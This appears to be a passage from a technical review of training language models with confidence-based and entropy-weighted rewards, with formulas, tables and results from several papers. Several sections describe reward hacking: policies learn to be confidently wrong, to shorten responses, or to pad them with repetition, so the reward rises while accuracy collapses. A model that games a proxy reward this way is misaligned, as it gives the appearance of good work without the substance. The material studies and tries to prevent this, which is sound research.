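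These collapses happened even though no gradient passes through Intuitor's rewards, which is effectively a stop-gradient. Lu and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a policy that writes only two tokens. The first token selects one of three branches, and the distribution of the second token is fixed within each branch. At first, the policy usually takes a low-confidence branch that leads to a wrong answer. The second branch is correct and has higher confidence, while the third is wrong, rarely taken and has the highest confidence. If the branches have certainty scores $d$ of 0, 1 and 2, training multiplies each branch's initial probability by a factor proportional to $e^{d\theta}$, where $\theta$ grows with each update.

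| $\theta$ | Hesitant and wrong | Correct | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

Accuracy first rises from 19% to 52%, because the model is more confident in the correct branch than in its usual mistake. But the reward continues to favour the branch with the highest confidence, which is wrong, and accuracy then falls towards zero. The second-token distributions never sharpen, so the whole effect comes from the policy's choice of text, which a stop-gradient does not restrict. The proof leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty would slow the process or halt it partway.

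In a similar example from the real runs, a problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then the sum of the proper divisors of that result. An early Intuitor checkpoint answered correctly. The final checkpoint calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list of divisors, checked the list repeatedly and got the wrong answer. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the early checkpoint's correct response.

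### How long the gains last

Zhang and colleagues compared self-certainty, negative token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. Performance generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the policy's entropy. For negative token entropy, this follows directly because the expected reward is the negative of the average entropy.

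The models also used fewer connecting words, such as "but" and "wait", which tend to be high-entropy tokens. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that this decline at first reduces excessive hesitation but later makes the model commit too early. Qwen2.5-Math, which already had extensive mathematical training, continued to improve.

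Models gained more when they started out more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Models with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved substantially, while those at 0.44 or below barely improved. Entropy may not be the only cause, because mixing parameters also changes other things, including how well a model follows the answer format, and their analysis attributed the early gains to better format following.

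#### Rewarding the most common answer

A majority-vote reward gives 1 to responses that agree with the most common answer in the group and 0 to the rest. It does not use token probabilities, but agreement between responses is also a form of confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when training repeats this process. If each round finds the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, measured from the policy at the start of the round, the probability $p$ of the majority answer becomes

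$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Suppose 40% of the responses give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one and the rest are scattered. With $\beta=1$, the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 21%, 10% and 4%. If the right answer had started at 40%, its share would have grown just as quickly.

He, Zuo and colleagues state as a theorem that the policy converges geometrically on its initial majority answer. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. These assumptions don't prove the theorem, because the probability could keep rising but level off below 100%. The geometric rate holds if every round reaches its optimum, but a single gradient step does not reach it.

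Their experiments still agree with the general prediction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's set of about 17,000 problems. Training with majority voting as the reward at first matched or exceeded training on the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses across five confidence rewards, and training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

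The way the policy failed depended on the reward's formula:

- **Probability of the whole response.** Responses became very short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have 0.00003.
- **Average entropy or log-probability.** Responses filled up with repetition. If 100 tokens average 0.5 nats, adding 300 near-certain ones lowers the average to about 0.125.
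- **Self-certainty and majority voting.** Performance declined more gradually, without a collapse in the first pass through the data.

Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding can raise it too, as the appended problems showed.

He, Zuo and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

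Confidence rewards can also teach a model about problems it doesn't already solve. In another experiment, the model trained on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident response was usually wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two other problems correctly. Becoming more decisive helped on those other problems because the model's confidence happened to favour the right answers. He, Zuo and colleagues therefore recommend these rewards for training on small datasets, such as the problems a model has to answer at test time, because this shifts the policy less broadly.

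### Voting over certainty profiles

Lu and colleagues try to make self-certainty harder to exploit with a method called selective internal feedback (SIF). An average can be high because a few passages are extremely certain, so SIF compares whole profiles:

1. Sort each response's tokens from most to least certain, and average their self-certainty within ten windows of 100 tokens spread evenly over this ranking.
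2. Count one response as beating another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 to the rest.
4. Leave responses shorter than 550 tokens out of the update, and skip any group whose rewards are all equal.

In a group of eight, a response has to beat six others, which at most two can do. Often none does, and the group then has no effect on training, whereas Intuitor reinforces at least one response unless all its scores are equal.

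The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks after training on MATH. The SIF scores come from the final checkpoint. The other trained models' scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
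| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO, reference answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF beat GRPO on both Qwen models, even though GRPO used reference answers. SIF's reward contains no information about correctness, so its lead probably comes from something else, such as the exclusion of short responses.

Controls on Qwen3-1.7B rule out some simpler explanations for SIF's stability. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses under Intuitor's reward led to final accuracies of 0%, 3% and 15%, respectively. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty led to 75.9% accuracy at step 20 but 6.1% at the end of training.

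In another test, Lu and colleagues removed the windows from SIF and compared average self-certainty directly. This variant is equivalent to the top-two rule, because beating three quarters of the others in a group of eight means ranking first or second. After 40 steps of training on the test problems, it averaged 46.8, nearly matching full SIF's 47.2. However, the longer run shows that a 40-step comparison reveals little about stability.

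SIF weakens the incentive to be confident without removing it. A policy can no longer get a high score by being extremely certain in a few places, but it still scores higher by being more certain than its peers almost everywhere, even when it is wrong. With SIF, the accuracy of training responses fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. SIF's run on MATH lasted only 115 steps, so SIF may have postponed the collapse rather than prevented it.

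### Tying confidence to evidence

One safeguard is to add a reward for correct answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues did this by averaging Intuitor's advantages with those of GRPO. If only the third response is correct in the example with self-certainties of 56, 54, 53 and 53, its combined advantage is (1.73 − 0.82)/2 = 0.46. The first response, which is wrong but most confident, gets (−0.58 + 1.63)/2 = 0.53, so training would reinforce it more strongly than the correct one. In practice, the mixture scored 63.2 on MATH500, between Intuitor's 61.2 and GRPO's 63.6.

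One pass with Intuitor followed by one with GRPO scored 67.2, compared with 64.4 for two passes with GRPO. Rewarding confidence may be useful for teaching a model to write coherent, well-formatted answers, as long as training switches to a checker before the reward starts to reinforce confident mistakes.

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a self-certainty reward at every step and a more heavily weighted reward for completing the task, to keep it from becoming overconfident in wrong behaviour. The larger weight limits how far training can increase confidence at the expense of success. But among attempts that all fail, the most confident one still gets the highest reward.

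#### Confidence in the model's own answer

HyTuning, from Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combines self-certainty with imitation of verified solutions. It is intended for fields such as cybersecurity, where expert solutions are scarce and confident errors are costly. For each response to a problem with a verified solution, it measures how much the reasoning builds up confidence in the answer $\hat y$ that the model itself gave:

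$$P=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\!\big(0,\ \log\pi(\hat y\mid o_{\le t})-\log\pi(\hat y\mid o_{\le t-1})\big)$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is the prompt and the reasoning up to step $t$. The objective weights self-certainty by $w=\alpha(1-e^{-\tau P})$ and the verified solution by $1-w$, where $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are constants. If the reasoning barely supports the answer, the model mostly learns from the verified solution.

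With 100 verified solutions and 3,000 unlabelled questions, HyTuning raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on four benchmarks, three in cybersecurity and one general, from 39.8% to 54.1%. Intuitor reached 49.4% and imitation alone reached 47.8%. When Ma and colleagues gave the two objectives fixed equal weights, average accuracy was lower than when they left out the verified solutions, so how the two objectives are combined matters.

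HyTuning also made fewer confident mistakes than Intuitor. Ma and colleagues ranked answers with a confidence measure that neither method had used in training. The error score for the most confident 5% was 6.8 for HyTuning and 28.3 for Intuitor. Even so, four of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers on one benchmark were wrong.

The model is still rewarded for being confident, because self-certainty is the only reward on unlabelled questions. Even where a verified solution exists, $P$ measures support for the model's own answer, so an argument that builds steadily towards a wrong conclusion increases the weight on self-certainty. Four experts rated the reasoning and found poorly supported conclusions mostly at low values of $P$, but higher values did not consistently mean better reasoning. Self-certainty kept rising during training, though it stayed below Intuitor's.

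#### Confidence in the known answer

If the reward is the policy's confidence in the correct answer, becoming more certain of a wrong answer lowers the score. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reward to questions about images. It scores each reasoning step by the change in the log-probability of the known answer, as PACR does, and adds the usual reward for a correct final answer.

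This removes the incentive to be confident for its own sake. Suppose the evidence in a response leaves a 60% chance that the answer is A and a 40% chance that it is B. If the policy gives A a probability of $q$, the expected log-probability of the correct answer is

$$0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=0.6$, where it equals −0.67. At $q=0.99$ it falls to −1.85, so overconfidence lowers the expected reward. Self-certainty and majority voting would both push $q$ towards 1. The reward can still reinforce poor reasoning that happens to make the right answer more likely, such as a lucky guess stated early, but it no longer reinforces confidence in a wrong answer. However, every training problem needs a known answer, which gives up Intuitor's main advantage.

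PDCR introduces a new way to scale these step scores. In the responses Yoon and colleagues examined, about 30% of the steps described the image, and the rest were text reasoning about it. When all the steps are scaled together, the reasoning steps set the range because they are more common. PDCR therefore computes how much more probable each step is with the real image than with a blank one, splits the steps into two groups by this difference, and scales each group separately. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

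| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| GRPO, resampling prompts with uniform outcomes | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| PACR | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| PDCR, random groups | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| PDCR | 45.2 | 52.9 |

PACR, which rewards the model's confidence in the known answer, scored 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than GRPO, but only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than GRPO with resampling. Separating image steps from text steps added another 0.7 to 0.8 points. Grouping the steps at random gave almost none of that second improvement, so the improvement depends on telling the two kinds of step apart.

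## How uncertainty changes over training runs

Rewarding a model for confidence keeps lowering its uncertainty until accuracy suffers. Weighting a verifiable reward by entropy mostly avoids this pressure, but training recomputes the weights for each batch from a policy that the previous batch has changed. Records of whole runs show how far the model's uncertainty moves. The cause is harder to identify, because reinforcement learning changes a policy's uncertainty with or without entropy weights.

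### Whether the same positions stay uncertain

Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with ordinary DAPO for 1,360 steps. They had the final model answer each question in six benchmarks 16 times, then recomputed the entropy of every token in those responses with earlier checkpoints. Of the positions in the final model's top fifth by entropy, 86.67% were also in the base model's top fifth, compared with the 20% expected from two unrelated rankings. The overlap with the base model fell in two drops, from 98.7% at step 112 to 93.0% at step 160, and from 93.0% at step 800 to about 87% soon afterwards.

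The run gave every token the same credit weight, so the figure shows only that ordinary training leaves the set of uncertain positions mostly intact. It doesn't show whether the set stays intact when a method uses entropy to select which tokens to train on.

The measurement also holds the text fixed, so it can miss increases in uncertainty that come from the policy writing different text. Zhao and colleagues observed this in a CreditFilter run. Over five steps from step 250, the average entropy of newly written responses rose from 2.08 to 3.27 nats, while the average on responses sampled before those steps rose by only 0.017 nats.

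### What one update does to entropy

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive an approximate formula for how one update changes the entropy at a position:

$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}\,\frac{A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the number of tokens in the group and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability when the policy sampled it. The indicator is 0 if clipping removes the token's update and 1 otherwise. The change therefore depends on clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at the position. The last bracket is positive when the token's surprisal is below the entropy. Reinforcing such a token lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. Both effects reverse when the token's surprisal is above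 the entropy.

In standard GRPO runs on three Qwen2.5 models, the formula's estimates correlated at about 0.4 with the measured changes, while the correlation for an earlier estimate based on covariance was close to zero. The new formula usually gets the order of the changes roughly right, but it leaves over 80% of the variance unexplained. One likely reason is that the derivation treats each position's logits as independent, even though all positions share the same parameters.

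The formula leaves out the shifts in the logits of the unsampled tokens. *STARE* includes them, which gives the exact rate of change for a single position with its own logits:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-A\Big[\pi(\log\pi+H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H)\Big]$$

For a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and an advantage of 1 or −1, the rates are as follows:

| Token drawn | Share of draws | Entropy after success | Entropy after failure |
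|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier token | 90% | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| Other token | 10% | +0.356 | −0.356 |

The more likely token is drawn nine times as often, but each draw has a ninth of the effect, so the changes cancel on average if success doesn't depend on the token. *STARE* proves that this holds for any distribution.

Any net drift in entropy must come from a link between the token and the outcome. If the likelier token succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average rate of entropy change is −0.057, and if the success rates are swapped, it is +0.057. Ordinary training therefore lowers entropy where the policy already prefers the better option and raises it where the policy is confidently wrong. A detached weight that depends only on the text so far multiplies the average change at its position, so it changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

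Across a whole batch, however, weights can change whether entropy rises or falls. Suppose that entropy falls by 0.10 in total at confident positions and rises by 0.06 at uncertain ones. The net change is −0.04 with uniform weights, but +0.04 if confident positions have a weight of 0.2 and uncertain ones a weight of 1.

*STARE* argues that batches are usually close to this tipping point. Let $\Lambda$ be the net fall in entropy under uniform weights and $\Gamma$ the rise that comes from surprising tokens in successful responses. Multiplying the advantages of those tokens by

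$$W^*=1+\frac{\Lambda}{\Gamma}$$

balances the two. If $\Lambda$ is 3 and $\Gamma$ is 60, a weight of 1.05 is enough. Under the paper's assumptions, the required extra weight shrinks in proportion to response length. The credit weights in CreditFilter differ by a factor of ten within a correct response, and those in EAPO by a factor of four. Weights that large could easily reverse the direction of entropy, whether or not they put credit on the right tokens.

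### Drift without entropy weights

Several settings that don't directly target token entropy can also change it substantially. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed one setting at a time. The model's entropy before training appears to have been about 0.37 nats. Unless the table says otherwise, they made four updates per batch and set both clipping limits to 0.2. The last column shows average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

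| Training | Entropy after training (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| Upper clipping limit of 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| No penalties | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| No reinforcement | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Some reinforced tokens dropped at random | 0.058 | 44.9 |
| Entropy bonus of Cheng and colleagues | 0.017 | 45.5 |

Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 increased the final entropy thirtyfold. DAPO uses the same 0.28 limit, so entropy can move in opposite directions in DAPO and GRPO baselines even without an entropy weight. Training on less diverse problems lowered entropy.

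Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages cause entropy collapse. *STARE* attributes it more specifically to the unsurprising tokens among them, which make up most of a successful response. Training without penalties ended at almost the same entropy as plain GRPO, which is consistent with both explanations.

On average, though, uncertainty at a position should move in the same direction whether training uses only successes or only failures. Clipping may explain part of the difference. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events early in GRPO training and found that they fell mainly on improbable tokens, whose probability ratios change fastest. Updates from these tokens would otherwise balance the frequent small changes from likely tokens. Without them, reinforcement mostly sharpens distributions and penalties mostly flatten them. In the two rows with no clipping and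 one update per batch, entropy ended much higher than in standard GRPO, which supports this explanation.

Once entropy starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. *STARE* describes a loop in which a sharper policy samples fewer surprising tokens, so the next batch has fewer updates that could raise entropy, and the tipping weight $W^*$ rises. A rise in entropy sustains itself in the same way.

Ordinary training can also make the signal less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher average token probabilities than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that both averages were higher after GRPO and the gap between them was narrower. A negative entropy coefficient, which speeds up entropy collapse, made this worse. Credit weights that compare tokens within one response don't need that gap, but a policy that has become confident in its wrong responses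 will also show less uncertainty at the tokens where it makes mistakes.

### A run in which entropy set the weights

The CreditFilter runs by Zhao and colleagues show more directly what happens when entropy sets the weights. The batch entropy fell to about 0.1 nats within 25 steps. In the main run it then recovered, stayed between 0.7 and 2.2 nats for about 200 steps, and spiked briefly to 4.4 nats around step 290.

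Without further evidence, we can attribute little of this change in uncertainty to the credit weights. All nine plotted runs showed the same early fall in uncertainty, including DAPO and GRPO with uniform credit. Uncertainty remained collapsed in GRPO but recovered in DAPO, staying above 3 nats from step 263. CreditFilter's upper clipping limit was 0.27, close to DAPO's 0.28, so the clipping limit probably accounts for much of the recovery in both.

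The profile of uncertainty within responses also changed. Zhao and colleagues measured it by ranking each response's tokens by entropy and fitting a curve to the average fork probability at each rank. The profile's width is the share of the ranking over which that probability halves.

| Step | Width, correct responses | Width, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.126 |
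| 100 | 0.100 | 0.218 |
| 200 | 0.099 | 0.223 |
| 250 | 0.076 | 0.346 |
| 300 | 0.053 | 0.327 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.341 |

By the end, correct responses had their uncertainty packed into half as much of the ranking, and wrong responses had theirs spread over twice as much. (Step 350 is missing because 28% of the responses reached the length limit and dropped out of the measurement, which makes its widths incomparable.)

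CreditFilter's weights did not follow this change. In wrong responses, they halve every 14% of the ranking throughout training. At step 400, a token 34% of the way down therefore had 19% of the top weight, although its fork probability was still about half that of the top token. In correct responses, the mismatch went the other way. Zhao and colleagues report that the squared cosine between the weights and the moving profile never fell below 0.83 at the comparable checkpoints, but this measure was a poor guide to accuracy when they compared weight curves in training.

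#### Weights that follow the profile

A second version, CreditFilter-D, estimates both widths from every batch and moves the current widths a tenth of the way towards the new estimates. It also drops the minimum weight in correct responses and rescales the weights so that correct and wrong responses have the same average. On MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it scored 88.7, 36.7 and 26.8, compared with 87.6, 33.8 and 27.7 for the first version, which keeps its widths fixed. A version with the same rescaling but fixed widths scored 84.0, 33.1 and 24.3. Updating the widths during training may therefore help, but each score comes from a single run.

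For wrong responses, the tracked width reached its permitted maximum of 0.40 by step 290 and ended between 0.28 and 0.37, similar to the profile in the fixed run. For correct responses, it ended between 0.13 and 0.18, about three times the width in the fixed run. The two policies differed mainly in their token weights and ended with different uncertainty profiles, as one would expect if the weights affect the signal. But the two measurements used different samples of responses, and chance differences between runs could also contribute. Measurements of the width under uniform credit would help, but the published ones cover only the CreditFilter runs.

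Tracking also shows that suitable weights depend on the stage of training. After step 290, it reached widths close to the doubled widths that did badly when Zhao and colleagues used them from the first step.

#### When high entropy stops marking decisions

In the main run, CreditFilter applied the entropy weights in full for 64% of steps and fell back completely to uniform credit for 8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when batch entropy is high, many uncertain tokens reflect only a choice between interchangeable wordings, so the ranking no longer identifies decisions. The widening profile in wrong responses is consistent with this, because fork probability counts a choice between synonyms as much as a choice of method.

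The hypothesis remains untested. A test would resample continuations from the policy during an entropy spike and check whether its most uncertain tokens still change the chance of success. Turning the fallback off lowered the three scores by 3.4, 1.1 and 4.4 points. Changing only the order of the training problems can shift scores by more than this, so the drop is weak evidence that the method needs the fallback.

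Other methods also regulate entropy. *STARE* applies its extra weights only while batch entropy is below a target. In Zhao and colleagues' run with a target of 0.3 nats, it applied them only between steps 10 and 39 and was identical to DAPO for the rest of training. According to Jin and colleagues, the training recipe for QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, includes AEPO, which drops failed responses from the update depending on the model's entropy. AEPO uses entropy to weight whole responses, not to divide credit among the tokens within them.

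### Longer responses and higher entropy

Yeo and colleagues recorded response length and entropy for several methods trained on Qwen3-4B. The entropy-based methods all produced longer responses than GRPO. Cheng and colleagues' additive bonus ended with the highest entropy. EAPO's entropy stayed above GRPO's later in training but ended below that of the bonus and HAPO.

EAPO was nevertheless the most accurate, averaging 72.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the bonus, 70.8 for HAPO and 70.4 for GRPO. Response length doesn't seem to explain its lead, because the other models were still less accurate when Yeo and colleagues made them continue writing until their responses were about as long. Entropy and accuracy were also only loosely connected in the GRPO experiments of Jin and colleagues, where final entropies ranged from 0.015 to 0.884 nats while average accuracy stayed within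 about three points.

Yeo and colleagues used a DAPO-style configuration, whereas Jin and colleagues used plain GRPO and found, like Cheng and colleagues, that training with the additive bonus ended with slightly lower entropy than the baseline. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy began to fall, it fell faster with the bonus or GTPO than with GRPO. Their explanation is that uncertain tokens have the largest entropy changes, so giving them more credit amplifies the existing trend. This agrees with the calculation for a single position, where a weight changes how fast entropy moves but not its direction. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they took more updates from each batch, with entropy falling faster under the symmetric clipping limit and rising faster under the raised one.

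Hao and colleagues also built a method on nearly the opposite principle. STEER lowers a token's weight as the estimated size of its entropy change grows:

$$\lambda=\exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{|\Delta H|}{\max|\Delta H|}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is set so that the smallest weight is 0.7. Because the largest changes tend to occur at uncertain positions, STEER often lowers the weights of tokens that the high-entropy mask keeps. Over two training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2 for GRPO and 44.8 for the mask. If lowering the weights of these tokens can help more than selecting them, some of the gains from token weights may come from steadier entropy rather than better credit assignment.

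### Separating the weights from ordinary training

Isolating the effect of entropy weights requires changing them while holding the rest of training constant. Zhao and colleagues did this in runs that continued training for five steps. The table shows the change in average entropy on responses sampled before those steps.

| Checkpoint | Batch entropy at start (nats) | Change, entropy weights | Change, uniform weights |
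|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter, step 250 | 1.90 | +0.017 | +0.077 |
| CreditFilter, step 275 | 3.24 | −0.085 | −0.016 |
| CreditFilter, step 300 | 3.25 | −0.102 | −0.232 |
| DAPO, step 300 | 4.10 | −0.219 | −0.248 |

Entropy weights left entropy lower than uniform weights did in the first two cases and higher in the last two. This fits the earlier conclusion that detached weights do not inherently push uncertainty up or down. On newly written responses, entropy weights did make a large difference at step 250, where batch entropy had risen by 1.19 nats with entropy weights and by 0.51 nats with uniform weights.

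Even this comparison is confounded, because the uniform weights were about five times as large on average. The Adam optimiser eventually cancels such a factor, but not in the first few steps after a switch. The uniform continuation moved the parameters almost twice as far at step 250.

Shuffled weights give a better control, because they keep the same range of weights and remove only the connection with entropy. Zhao and colleagues included such a run in their accuracy comparison. It trained on about 5 billion tokens, compared with 6.04 billion for CreditFilter and 2.87 billion for DAPO. Every step used the same number of responses, so about two thirds of CreditFilter's extra response length over DAPO appeared even when the weights were not matched to entropy. Batch entropy exceeded 1.5 nats in 58% of the shuffled run's steps, compared with 36% of CreditFilter's. Long responses and high entropy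 therefore do not show that the weights have found the important tokens. They could come from the way CreditFilter damps successes on easy problems, which the shuffled run also did, or from any uneven weights. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, dropping reinforced tokens at random also tripled the final entropy.

What shuffling can't show is whether it matters that the weights come from the policy in training. That requires a further run in which a frozen copy of the starting model reads the same responses and supplies the entropies. A decisive experiment would compare three policies trained from the same checkpoint on the same problems:

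- one with weights from its own current entropies
- one with weights from the frozen copy's entropies
- one with its current entropies shuffled among the tokens of each response

The live, frozen and shuffled runs should all use the same weight curve over the ranks, so that the average weight and the spread of weights stay equal. The frozen copy never changes, so its weights can respond to new text but not to changes in the policy's confidence. If the live and frozen runs had similar entropy and accuracy, the feedback loop would matter little. If only the live run drifted, the weights would be distorting the entropy they are computed from. A gap between the frozen and shuffled runs would measure the value of ordering by entropy without the feedback loop.

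Zhao and colleagues ran the live and shuffled versions but not the frozen one. The supervised experiment by Wang, Salzmann and colleagues compared live and frozen selection but had no shuffled version. Its result also may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The text is fixed in supervised fine-tuning, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can start producing text that the frozen copy has never produced and is uncertain about for unrelated reasons. Periodically refreshing the frozen copy would limit this problem but partly restore the feedback loop.

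Telling the runs apart by accuracy alone would take a lot of compute. The difference between CreditFilter and DAPO on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across three problem orders, so it would take about a dozen pairs of runs for a true gap of 5 points to reach two standard errors. Each CreditFilter run took about 145 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Entropy profiles and resampled forking values at a few checkpoints might reveal a feedback loop with fewer runs, because they measure the signal directly.
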